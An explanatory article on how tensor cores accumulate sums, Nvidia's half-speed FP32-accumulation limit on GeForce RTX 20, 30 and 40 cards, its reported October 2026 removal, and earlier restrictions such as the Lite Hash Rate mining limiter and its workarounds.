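# The October 2026 removal of Nvidia's half-speed AI limit on GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 graphics cards

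## How a graphics card does AI arithmetic

In October 2026, independent developers released free tools that remove a speed limit from three generations of Nvidia's gaming graphics cards, the GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. The limit makes these cards run one common kind of AI arithmetic at half the speed their chips can reach. Removing it doubles the RTX 4090's peak rate for that arithmetic, but real workloads gain much less and chatbots generate text about as fast as before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* (2026).

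A graphics card is a circuit board with its own processor (the GPU, or graphics processing unit) and its own memory. Drawing a game means repeating the same simple calculation for millions of pixels, so a GPU has many processing blocks (Nvidia calls them streaming multiprocessors) that work at the same time. GPUs also suit AI because running an AI model mostly means repeating one simple calculation an enormous number of times.

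A language model or an image generator is a chain of layers. Each output of a typical layer is a weighted sum. The computer multiplies each input by a weight, which is a number fixed during training, and adds up the products. Every output has its own set of weights. All the weights together form one table, or matrix, and the inputs for many words or images form a second, so computing the layer means multiplying the two matrices. Transformers, the design behind most language models, spend much of their time on such multiplications, according to *Tensor Cores*, a handbook page from the AI software company Modular.

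Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns gives a result with M × N entries. Each entry is a sum of K products, so the chip does M × N × K multiplications and about as many additions. In one example in Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, both matrices have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, so multiplying them takes about 550 billion multiply-adds.

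### One step of a tensor core

Since 2017 Nvidia has built special units for this job into its chips. A tensor core multiplies small blocks of numbers and adds up the results. In one step it computes

D = A × B + C

where A and B are small blocks cut from the two big matrices, C holds the running totals so far, and D holds the new running totals. For a single entry of D, the step looks like this:

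d = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₈b₈ + c

In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) worked out how eleven Nvidia GPUs behave internally by feeding them chosen numbers and comparing the results with a software model. On most of the Ampere (RTX 30 series) and Ada (RTX 40 series) generation cards they tested, a tensor core with 16-bit inputs adds eight products and the old total in one go.

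If the total is 100 and the eight products are 3, 1, −2, 5, 0, 4, −1 and 2, the step adds their sum, 12, to make 112. The next step starts from that total. Adding up 4,096 products takes 512 such steps. Engineers call this process accumulation, and the accumulator is where the total is held.

The programmer can choose between two modes, which differ in how precisely the chip keeps that total. Nvidia's programming guide, quoted in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024), guarantees at least 32-bit precision for the multiplications in both modes. It guarantees 32-bit precision for adding the results in one mode and only 16-bit precision in the other. Nvidia's half-rate limit slows the 32-bit mode.

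### The number formats

Computers store fractions in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a group of bits gives the exponent (how large or small the number is), and the remaining bits give the significant digits. More exponent bits allow a wider range of numbers, while more digit bits allow finer steps between neighbouring numbers.

| Format | Sign, exponent and digit bits | Largest number | Holds every whole number up to |
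|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 256 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 2,048 |

FP32 is the ordinary 32-bit format. TF32 is a shortened form of it for tensor cores, with the same range but fewer digits. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, so a model needs half as much memory as in FP32, but they divide those bits differently between range and precision. According to Nicholas Higham's *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (2018), FP16 gives about four significant decimal digits and BF16 about three, but BF16 covers practically the whole range of FP32. In FP16, numbers much above 65,504 overflow to infinity.

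### Why the running total needs more bits

Low precision does little harm to a single weight, but it can make a long sum badly wrong. FP16 can hold every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to a running total of 2,048 should give 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 2,048, so the total doesn't change. Each later 1 is lost in the same way, so a program that adds up ten thousand ones like this finishes with 2,048. FP32 counts every 1 correctly until the total reaches 16,777,216.

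Higham's example was the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. Readers who repeated the sum found that the total stopped growing at about 7.09 after 513 terms in FP16 and at about 5.06 after 65 terms in BF16. In FP32 it kept growing for about two million terms.

Tensor cores reduce the problem slightly. *Dissecting Tensor Cores via Microbenchmarks* (2022) found that in FP16 mode the hardware still computes each step at high precision and rounds only the result. If every product is 1, the total therefore grows by eight at a time and stops growing at 16,384 instead of 2,048. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (Wang, Choi and colleagues at IBM, 2018) measured the same effect with random numbers that averaged 1, using IBM's own 16-bit format, which has one digit bit fewer than FP16. The total stopped growing after about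 4,096 numbers, while an FP32 total kept growing linearly. Summing the numbers in groups of 32 and then adding up the group totals removed most of the error.

In a real model, many products are negative and partly cancel the positive ones, so the totals often stay small and cause no problems. Wang and colleagues point out that the risk is greatest when the numbers are mostly on one side of zero or a few of them are very large.

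The extra bits matter most in training. Narang, Diamos and colleagues at Baidu and Nvidia found in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) that some networks trained on FP16 numbers fell short of their normal accuracy unless the chip accumulated in FP32. With FP32 accumulation and a few other precautions, the image classifier ResNet-50 reached 76.04% accuracy, compared with 75.92% when trained entirely in FP32. Using 16-bit inputs with a 32-bit total became the usual way to train. Wang and colleagues later trained networks with 16-bit totals and lost only a little accuracy, but they needed the grouping trick to do it.

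Inference, the running of a finished model, tolerates more error than training, but it often uses FP32 accumulation too, partly because of the input format. BF16 has become the de facto standard for running language models, according to *ZipServ* (2026), and the tensor-core modes that Khattak and Mikaitis list offer FP16 accumulation for FP16 inputs but not for BF16 or TF32. A model run in BF16 on tensor cores therefore uses FP32 accumulation, which runs at half speed on a GeForce card. According to TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026), "most training and plenty of inference" rely on FP32 accumulation.

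Some programmers instead choose FP16 totals for speed, though they have to check that this works in each case. *SageAttention* (2024) is a faster method for attention, the part of a model that works out which pieces of the input are relevant to one another. It uses FP16 accumulation for one of attention's two matrix multiplications because this runs twice as fast on an RTX 3090 or 4090, with no measured loss of accuracy across the layers of two models. Its successor, *SageAttention2++* (2025), has to scale its numbers down first so that the totals stay below 65,504.

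### Peak rate, matrix speed and program speed

Chip makers state arithmetic speed in TFLOPS, trillions of operations per second, and count a multiplication and an addition as two. The figure on a specification sheet is normally the peak rate, the fastest speed at which the chip can issue the operation. Nobody has to run a program to get it. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* multiplies the number of multiprocessors by the clock rate, by the multiply-adds that each one completes per clock cycle, and by two. For the A100, a data-centre card, that is

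108 × 1.41 billion × 1,024 × 2 ≈ 312 trillion

or 312 TFLOPS in FP16. The half-rate limit halves the number of multiply-adds per cycle and leaves the other factors alone, which is why lifting it can double the peak rate exactly.

Matrix-multiplication speed is measured by timing the card as it multiplies whole matrices, and it is usually lower than the theoretical peak. The software divides the result into tiles and assigns them to the card's multiprocessors, but the tiles rarely divide evenly among them. Nvidia's matrix guide describes a multiplication that splits into exactly 108 tiles, one for each multiprocessor of an A100. Widening one matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raises the number of tiles to 117. The chip processes 108 at once, then spends nearly as long again on the last nine while the other 99 multiprocessors are idle, so the measured speed roughly halves. Large matrices lose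 less speed this way, so two valid tests of the same card can give quite different TFLOPS figures.

A whole program gains even less, because it also does work that doesn't use the tensor cores. If a program spends 60% of its time multiplying matrices and that part becomes twice as fast, the whole program takes 70% as long as before, so it runs 43% faster. In a 2020 presentation on tensor-core performance, Nvidia showed a layer running six times as fast with tensor cores, inside a model that gained less than a factor of two. Nvidia's *Accelerating WinML and NVIDIA Tensor Cores* gives a tensor-core speedup of 16 to 20 times as a good result for single layers and about four times for a complete image model, as a rule of thumb.

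### Memory bandwidth

The chip has to fetch the weights from the card's memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from or write to that memory per second. Fetching and calculating can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the overall speed.

Arithmetic limits a task if the task needs more operations per byte of data than the card can do in the time it takes to move a byte. If it needs fewer, memory bandwidth is the limit. Nvidia makes this comparison for the V100, an older data-centre card with a peak of 125 TFLOPS and a bandwidth of about 900 gigabytes per second, which can do about 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples at once, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. With a single example, the layer needs only about one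 operation per byte, because the chip uses each two-byte weight it fetches for just one multiplication and one addition. By this estimate, the tensor cores then do useful work less than 1% of the time.

Both situations occur in every conversation with a language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During prompt processing, the card handles many tokens together, so it fetches each weight once and uses it many times. During token generation, it writes the answer one token at a time and reads nearly all the weights again for each one. Faster tensor cores therefore speed up prompt processing but do almost nothing for token generation, at least for one user on one card.

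Memory can also limit the speedup from removing the limit, even when arithmetic was the original bottleneck. A V100 with a hypothetical half-rate limit would have a peak of 62.5 TFLOPS and do about 69 operations per byte of memory traffic. Multiplying 128 tokens by a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights takes 124 operations per byte, so arithmetic would be the bottleneck. Without the limit, the card could do 139 operations per byte. Memory would then be the bottleneck, and the multiplication would run about 1.8 times as fast instead of twice.

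### Registers, VBIOS, firmware and driver

A chip's speed depends partly on settings stored in registers, which are small storage locations in its circuits. Some registers hold numbers in the middle of a calculation, while others hold settings that turn a feature on or off or select a speed. Registers generally lose their contents when the power goes off, so something has to write the settings again at every start.

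Firmware is software that runs on a device itself, mostly out of the user's sight. A graphics card stores its start-up firmware, the VBIOS, in a memory chip on the board. Nvidia signs the VBIOS cryptographically so that the card can reject an altered copy. Replacing the stored version is called "flashing" the VBIOS, and a failed flash can leave a card unable to start. The driver is ordinary software on the computer's disk that the operating system uses to control the card. Users update it routinely.

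When someone turns on the computer, the VBIOS runs first. It sets up the card's memory, sets basic clock speeds and puts a picture on the screen. The operating system then starts and loads the driver, which takes control of the card, loads more firmware into small control processors inside the GPU and writes further settings into registers. Games and AI programs can send work to the card only after that. According to TechSpot, the first of the October 2026 tools runs just before the driver loads, so its users don't flash the VBIOS or modify the driver.

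## 2018 to 2025: Nvidia sets half speed on its gaming cards

Nvidia published the half-rate limit before it sold the first card that had it. The GeForce RTX 20 cards, built on the Turing chip generation, were the first gaming cards with tensor cores. On 14 September 2018, Burnes (2018), in *NVIDIA Turing Architecture Deep Dive Whitepaper Available Now For Download*, announced an 87-page technical paper on Turing. The same day, Fletcher (2018), in *Tracing The Groundwork Of NVIDIA's Turing Architecture*, described the cards' release as "imminent".

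Nvidia's *Turing Architecture In-Depth*, a web version of the paper, has a table that lists speeds for both FP16 and FP32 accumulation. Nvidia's Founders Edition of the RTX 2080 Ti is listed at 113.8 TFLOPS with FP16 accumulation and 56.9 with FP32. The summary at the top of the article gives only the higher number, with a footnote saying that it assumes FP16 accumulation. Most training uses FP32 accumulation, so a reader who skipped both the footnote and the table would have expected twice the speed that the card reaches in that mode.

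Some buyers found out about the limit late. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Has Nvidia specified anywhere that Turing tensor cores have the same throughput*, one user had been trying to work out why the 2080 Ti's tensor cores were half as fast as those of the Titan V, an older and more expensive card. The user concluded that Nvidia "did gimp the tensor cores" on its consumer models, and added that the company had documented it. In *Geforce RTX = half speed FP32 accumulate (in mixed prec. mode)*, a thread on the forum of the AI course fast.ai, a student who had hoped to buy an RTX card for training wondered whether the limit made 16-bit training pointless.

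### The published rates

Nvidia printed the same two rows for every later generation. The table below combines figures from Nvidia's *Ada GPU Architecture*, which covers the RTX 40 series, and *RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025), which covers the RTX 50 series. Nvidia posted the Blackwell paper the day before the RTX 5090 was due to go on sale, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*.

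| GeForce card | Tensor cores | Boost clock (GHz) | FP16 accumulation (TFLOPS) | FP32 accumulation (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 544 | 1.635 | 113.8 | 56.9 |
| RTX 3090 | 328 | 1.695 | 142.3 | 71.2 |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 336 | 1.860 | 160 | 80 |
| RTX 4090 | 512 | 2.520 | 330.3 | 165.2 |
| RTX 5090 | 680 | 2.407 | 419 | 209.5 |

From the RTX 30 series on, Nvidia's tables also give a doubled number after a slash, such as 165.2/330.4 for the RTX 4090 with FP32 accumulation. The doubled number applies only to models whose weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip half the multiplications. It's easy to mistake for the unlocked speed because the two are almost the same.

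The RTX 4090's peak rate follows from the formula for peak rates, with tensor cores in place of multiprocessors:

512 × 128 × 2 × 2.52 billion ≈ 330 trillion

Here 128 is the number of multiply-adds that each core completes per clock cycle. With FP32 accumulation it is only 64:

512 × 64 × 2 × 2.52 billion ≈ 165 trillion

The Ada paper confirms the 512 tensor cores and the clock speed. Nvidia's *Ampere GA102 GPU Architecture* (2021) gives the figure of 128 for the RTX 3080, a card one generation older. Ada's tensor cores must have the same rate, since no other whole number reproduces the 330.3 TFLOPS in Nvidia's table. Rates of 128 and 64 also reproduce the 5090's figures. Turing's tensor cores were smaller, with rates of 64 and 32, but each multiprocessor had eight of them instead of four.

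The limit applies to only some tensor core operations. Dividing Nvidia's figures by the number of cores and the clock speed gives the work per core per cycle, so a GeForce card can be compared with a workstation card that uses the same chip. On an RTX 4090, BF16 and TF32 run at half the workstation rate, while INT8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers, runs at the full rate. FP4, a 4-bit format that arrived with the RTX 50 series, also runs at the full rate, even though Nvidia lists it with FP32 accumulation. The "AI TOPS" figure in the 5090's specifications measures FP4 speed.

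Nvidia's papers give conflicting speeds for the RTX 4090 in FP8, an 8-bit format. The Ada paper lists the card at 660.6 TFLOPS with either kind of accumulation, while the Blackwell paper lists it at 330.3 TFLOPS with FP32 accumulation.

### The same chips in workstation cards

Nvidia uses most of its large graphics chips in both GeForce cards and workstation cards, which are for engineers, film studios and AI developers. The workstation cards have no half-rate limit. Tom's Hardware exempted the Turing and Ampere models in its report on the unlock and didn't mention the Ada one, but Nvidia's Ada paper for professional cards lists the RTX 6000 Ada at 364.2 TFLOPS with either kind of accumulation. Nvidia's Blackwell paper for professional cards (2025) repeats the figure, rounded to 364, and shows that the newest workstation card also runs at full speed.

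| Chip | GeForce card | FP16 / FP32 accumulation (TFLOPS) | Workstation card | FP16 / FP32 accumulation (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU102 (Turing) | RTX 2080 Ti | 113.8 / 56.9 | Quadro RTX 6000 | 130.5 / 130.5 |
| GA102 (Ampere) | RTX 3090 Ti | 160 / 80 | RTX A6000 | 154.8 / 154.8 |
| AD102 (Ada) | RTX 4090 | 330.3 / 165.2 | RTX 6000 Ada | 364.2 / 364.2 |
| GB202 (Blackwell) | RTX 5090 | 419 / 209.5 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | 503.8 / 503.8 |

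The RTX 3090 Ti and the RTX A6000 make the cleanest comparison, because both have all 336 of the chip's tensor cores enabled. The gaming card's slightly higher clock speed makes it about 3% faster with FP16 accumulation, but it is 48% slower with FP32 accumulation.

The workstation cards have other advantages for their price. The A6000 has 48 GB of memory, twice as much as the 3090 Ti, and Nvidia certifies it for professional software. Many AI buyers choose a card for its memory alone, since a model that doesn't fit on the card runs slowly or not at all.

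The limit also applied to a card that Nvidia presented as suitable for AI developers. Nvidia's Ampere paper describes the RTX 3090 as a card for "creators, data scientists, AI developers, and extreme gamers" and as 1.5 times as fast as the Titan RTX of the Turing generation. With FP32 accumulation, however, the 3090 peaks at 71 TFLOPS, little more than half the Titan's 130.5 TFLOPS. The Titan used the same processor as the RTX 2080 Ti with every block active, according to Tom's Hardware's review, and ran FP32 accumulation at the full rate.

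The L40, a data-centre card, doesn't fit the pattern either. It has the same chip, 568 tensor cores and 300-watt power limit as the RTX 6000 Ada, but the Ada paper lists it at only 181 TFLOPS in FP16, about half the RTX 6000 Ada's figure. The table doesn't include the accumulation mode. If the number is right, Nvidia applied the limit to at least one professional product as well.

### Why Nvidia might limit its own cards

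The usual explanation for the limit is market segmentation, which means selling similar products to different groups of customers at different prices. In *Odemykání GPU je zpět*, a Czech report on the October 2026 tools, Olšan calls the limit probably deliberate, a way to keep companies and server operators from buying cheap GeForce cards instead of professional ones. In 2018, before the first RTX card came out, PC Gamer's *Nvidia unveils Turing architecture, providing a glimpse inside the next GeForce cards* speculated that Nvidia might switch off the tensor cores on GeForce cards altogether to make its Quadro workstation cards more desirable. A review of the Titan RTX on 3DTested said Nvidia "artificially limits" the 2080 Ti to half rate.

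The price gap between workstation and gaming cards gives Nvidia a motive for the limit. Techgage listed the Quadro RTX 8000, a Turing workstation card with 48 GB of memory, at $5,500. The RTX 3090 Ti launched at $1,999 and the RTX 4090 at $1,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Ada Lovelace GPU Secrets*. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have given a public reason for the half-speed limit. Its architecture papers list the two rates one above the other but don't explain the difference. By contrast, the company announced its 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining and explained its purpose.

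Technical explanations are possible but fit the evidence poorly. Full-speed tensor cores use a lot of power, so Nvidia might have wanted to keep gaming cards cool. But the RTX A6000 and RTX 6000 Ada have no half-rate limit despite power limits of 300 watts, while the half-rate RTX 3090 Ti and RTX 4090 may draw 450 watts. Nvidia could also be using GeForce cards to sell chips with faulty FP32 accumulation circuits. Chip makers often sell partly defective chips as cheaper models, and the RTX 4090 has fewer working tensor cores than the RTX 6000 Ada. But faulty circuits couldn't explain why the October 2026 tools get the full rate out of ordinary gaming cards. Segmentation remains the best explanation, though it is an inference from Nvidia's products and prices.

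### Is this kind of pricing defensible?

The best argument for the limit is that gamers might otherwise pay more, even though slowing down a finished chip saves Nvidia nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 gamers would each pay up to $1,600 for a card and 40 firms would each pay up to $6,000, and ignore production costs. If Nvidia could sell only one card at one price, it would take in $224,000 at $1,600, when everyone buys, and $240,000 at $6,000, when only the firms buy. It would choose the higher price, and no gamer would get a card.

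If Nvidia sells two versions, it can charge gamers $1,600 and firms $6,000 and take in $400,000, provided a half-speed card is worth no more than $1,600 to a firm. Without the limit, a firm that valued the full-speed gaming card at $5,500 could buy one for $1,600 and be $3,900 better off. Nvidia then couldn't charge firms more than $2,100 for the professional card.

The result depends on the number of firms. With 20 firms instead of 40, a single model would bring in $192,000 at $1,600 and only $120,000 at $6,000, so Nvidia would sell the full-speed card to everyone at $1,600. Adding the limit in that market would raise the price for firms and give gamers a slower card at the same price. Outsiders can't observe what Nvidia's customers would pay, so they can't be sure which case is closer to reality, but the boom in AI spending has probably moved the market towards the 40-firm case.

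Even in the first case, the limit is a crude way to tell customers apart, because it slows students, hobbyists and small laboratories who do the same kind of work as large firms but can't afford workstation cards. TechSpot calls a used RTX 3090 the "go-to card" for running AI models at home, mainly because of its cheap 24 GB of memory. These buyers lose the most from the half rate, and Nvidia aimed its description of the 3090 partly at them.

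Nvidia's defenders can reply that it published the numbers in its specifications and that nobody paid for a speed it hadn't promised. This is a good answer to a charge of deception, at least for readers who read the specification tables, but it doesn't address the complaint that owners can't use the full capability of a chip they have bought.

### Why games appear unaffected

Games do most of their arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The ordinary processing cores of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, do as much FP32 work per clock cycle as those of the RTX 6000 Ada. Separate units handle ray tracing, which simulates how light travels through a scene.

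Games use tensor cores mainly for DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling). The card renders each frame at a lower resolution, and a neural network combines details from several frames into a sharper, larger image. According to Olšan, Nvidia seems not to have slowed the operations that DLSS needs, so the unlock should not make DLSS faster. This would especially disappoint owners of RTX 20 cards, which are slow at running the larger networks in recent versions of DLSS.

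The likely reason is that DLSS runs a finished network and doesn't train one. According to AnandTech's *The NVIDIA Titan V Deep Learning Deep Dive*, an earlier generation of tensor cores added up products in FP32 for training and in FP16 for inference, which means running a finished network. Turing also added faster whole-number modes, which Oh (2018), in *The NVIDIA Turing GPU Architecture Deep Dive*, linked to Nvidia's plan to sell tensor cores to gamers for inference. GeForce cards run both FP16 accumulation and the whole-number modes at full speed. But Nvidia's papers don't state which mode DLSS uses, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

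Even if DLSS did use the slower mode, the gain from removing the limit would be small. Nvidia's Ampere paper breaks down one frame of the game *Wolfenstein: Youngblood* on an RTX 2080 Super. The frame took 51 milliseconds on the ordinary cores alone, 20 with the ray-tracing units and 12 with DLSS as well. If the neural network accounted for 2 of those 12 milliseconds and the unlock doubled its speed, the frame would take 11 milliseconds, and the game would go from about 83 to 91 frames per second.

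## 2021 to mid-2026: earlier limits and attempts to remove them

The half-rate limit is one of several restrictions that Nvidia has put on finished chips. The best known is Lite Hash Rate (LHR), which slowed cryptocurrency mining on most RTX 30 cards. By mid-2026, miners, AI hobbyists and a university researcher had got past several of these restrictions, and Nvidia had once removed one itself by mistake.

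### Half speed for miners

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by having their computers compete to do an enormous number of calculations called hashes. Those who used graphics cards usually mined Ethereum. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that a single RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day in early 2021. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, and gamers found empty shelves and high prices.

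On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, due out a week later, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Wuebbling (2021) explained in a company blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that Nvidia wanted GeForce cards to go to gamers. Nvidia launched a separate line for miners, the CMP (Cryptocurrency Mining Processor) cards, which have no display outputs.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons. After an earlier mining boom, miners sold off their used cards, which hurt Nvidia's sales of new ones. Gamers have no use for second-hand CMP cards, so those wouldn't compete with new gaming cards, and Nvidia could price the line separately. But the first CMP cards weren't very good at mining. In Smith and Cutress's comparison, the fastest of the four models reached 86 million hashes per second on 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 reached 98 million on 224 watts.

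The limiter slowed the card down when the driver detected the memory pattern of Ethereum mining. Mining reads from random places in memory almost without pause, which Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, thought easy to tell apart from games and other computing. The half-rate limit needs no detection, because it applies to a type of arithmetic whichever program uses it.

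Smith and Cutress doubted that a limit in a driver would last, because miners needed only one driver without it, which they could keep using. But Nvidia told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing". The driver, the chip and the VBIOS had to complete a secure handshake, according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*.

### Nvidia's mistake and its repairs

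The limit on the RTX 3060 held for less than a month. In March 2021 Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers an early driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. Notebookcheck reported that the card's speed rose from 25 million hashes per second to between 45 and 50 million, which is 90 to 100% of full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver and said the driver had accidentally included internal development code.

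By then, copies of the driver were circulating. Nvidia relied on digital signatures to keep altered drivers off its cards, but this driver had a genuine signature, so the cards accepted it, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). The driver still had some of the limiter's checks, which looked for cards with a narrow connection to the computer or no monitor attached, both common in mining rigs.

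Nvidia couldn't repair the cards it had already sold, so it changed the new ones. On 29 April it released driver 466.27, which was newer than 470.05 despite the lower number. RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May needed this driver or a later one. Smith (2021) guessed in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that Nvidia had burned tiny fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older VBIOS versions, and that the new VBIOS rejected older drivers.

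On 18 May Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Earlier cards of these models mined at full speed, so card makers put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the boxes of the limited ones, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia did not limit the RTX 3090, which cost $1,500 and was less popular with miners.

The first widely used workaround came three months later. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that the mining program NBMiner had raised LHR cards from 50% to 68–70% of their full speed. Nvidia's later drivers seem to have cancelled this gain. In February 2022, Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs* reported that the RTX 3080 Ti was back to around 60 million hashes per second,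 about half of its full speed.

### The unlocker that installed malware

The same Tom's Hardware article was mainly about a new tool, the "Nvidia RTX LHR v2 Unlocker". Its developer, who used the name Sergey, promised that an altered VBIOS and drivers would give RTX 30 and workstation cards full mining speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX LHR BIOS v2 Unlocker Tool Bypasses Crypto Mining Restrictions* presented the tool as working and listed speeds by model. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 30-series ethereum mining limiter might've just gone up in smoke* reported that someone had finally bypassed the limit completely. Tom's Hardware was more careful, writing "supposedly" and advising readers to wait a few weeks, but it still linked to the tool.

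The installer unlocked nothing. Shilov reported in *Nvidia RTX LHR Mining Unlocker Is Malware* that it infected PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. It also searched for the computer's drives and used tricks to hinder analysis by security researchers. The news sites corrected their stories within days, and TweakTown's *Beware* retracted a report from the day before.

There had been warning signs. According to HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool?*, users had to install drivers that only Sergey supplied, and someone had already predicted on the tool's GitHub page that it would turn out to be fake. The attack needed little skill. The security company Datto found that its makers had built it from ready-made malware components. Datto's *What is Nvidia RTX-LHR v2 Unlocker and How Does it Work?* calls the method "community phishing" because it offers an online community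 what its members have been hoping for.

### Full removal in 2022

A working unlock arrived less than three months later, on 7 May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program ran most LHR cards at 100%, in a post reproduced by The Cryptonomist. Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* says NiceHash kept the method secret, presumably to make it harder for Nvidia to respond. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the Polish site Benchmark.pl tested the program on an RTX 3080 Ti and got 117 million hashes per second, up from 85–88 million. Until then, miners had reached 100% only by mining two currencies at once.

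QuickMiner ran only on Windows, but NBMiner released its own full unlock at almost the same time, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* reported that it worked on Linux. The RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, both new that year, had a revised limiter that took slightly longer to unlock. Later in May, NiceHash raised them to 90% of full mining speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

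Nvidia responded about a week later with driver 512.95. Mui reported in *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* that one YouTuber's RTX 3060 dropped from 46 million hashes per second to 25 million. Miners could go back to the previous driver, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* pointed out that they would miss more bug fixes and improvements for new games with each new release.

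In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, and the limit lost its purpose. The next month Nvidia released drivers for Windows and Linux that no longer slowed mining, according to Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. The evidence came from a Reddit user whose RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 million hashes per second, twice its limited speed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) noted that Nvidia didn't mention the change in its release notes.

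LHR had lasted about 20 months, and it's doubtful that it helped gamers much. TechPowerUp attributes the fall in card prices to the crash in cryptocurrency values and the end of Ethereum mining. Few miners moved to the CMP line either. By HotHardware's figures, Nvidia earned $24 million from it in one quarter and $3.42 billion from gaming products. Shilov thinks the limiter did make RTX 30 cards somewhat less attractive to miners, even though they kept finding ways around it.

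### Direct transfer between gaming cards

Another of Nvidia's driver limits affects people who run AI models on several gaming cards. Cards that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results. Professional cards can send this data directly to each other, but Nvidia's driver blocks this on GeForce cards, so the data has to pass through the computer's main memory.

Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its Linux driver, and volunteers maintain a modified version that turns direct transfer back on. In February 2026 a user with two RTX 3090s tried it with Qwen 3.5 35B, a language model with downloadable weights, and reported a gain of 10 to 30%. The user had also tuned another part of the AI software, and the comparison doesn't separate the two changes. The size of the combined gain is also unclear, because the user's table lists 90 to 197 tokens per second with both changes and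 about 35 to 65 without them, which would be a gain of far more than 30%.

### The CMP 170HX

Nvidia restricted one of its mining cards, the CMP 170HX, much more severely than any GeForce card. It came out on 1 September 2021 at $4,299, according to TechPowerUp, and uses the same chip design as the A100, Nvidia's top data-centre card at the time. It has most of the A100's memory bandwidth, which Ethereum mining needs, but Nvidia cut back almost everything that would make the card useful for other work.

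The owner's review *All GB/s without FLOPS*, with tests from October 2023, measured the damage. Most scientific software depends on a combined multiply-add instruction. In FP32 the card ran this instruction at 0.39 TFLOPS, which is slower than many ordinary processors. The chip has 70 active multiprocessors with 64 ordinary FP32 cores each, so its peak rate should be

70 × 64 × 2 × 1.41 billion ≈ 12.6 trillion

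or 12.6 TFLOPS, 32 times as much. (The review gives 25 TFLOPS, but its test program counted 128 cores per multiprocessor.) The tensor cores were no help in the one mode that the reviewer tried. Nvidia had also limited the card to 8 GB of usable memory and slowed its connection to the computer to less than 1 gigabyte per second.

The reviewer found that separate multiplications and additions still ran at 6.25 TFLOPS, about what 4,480 cores can do at one operation per clock cycle, so Nvidia appears to have slowed only the instruction that combines the two. A fluid simulation rewritten to avoid that instruction ran more than three times as fast and reached 90% of an A100's speed. This worked because memory bandwidth limits that kind of simulation. Few other programs are so easy to change, since they rely on ready-made libraries that use the combined instruction heavily. The reviewer thought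 it unlikely that anyone would remove the limits by altering the VBIOS, because Nvidia signs it.

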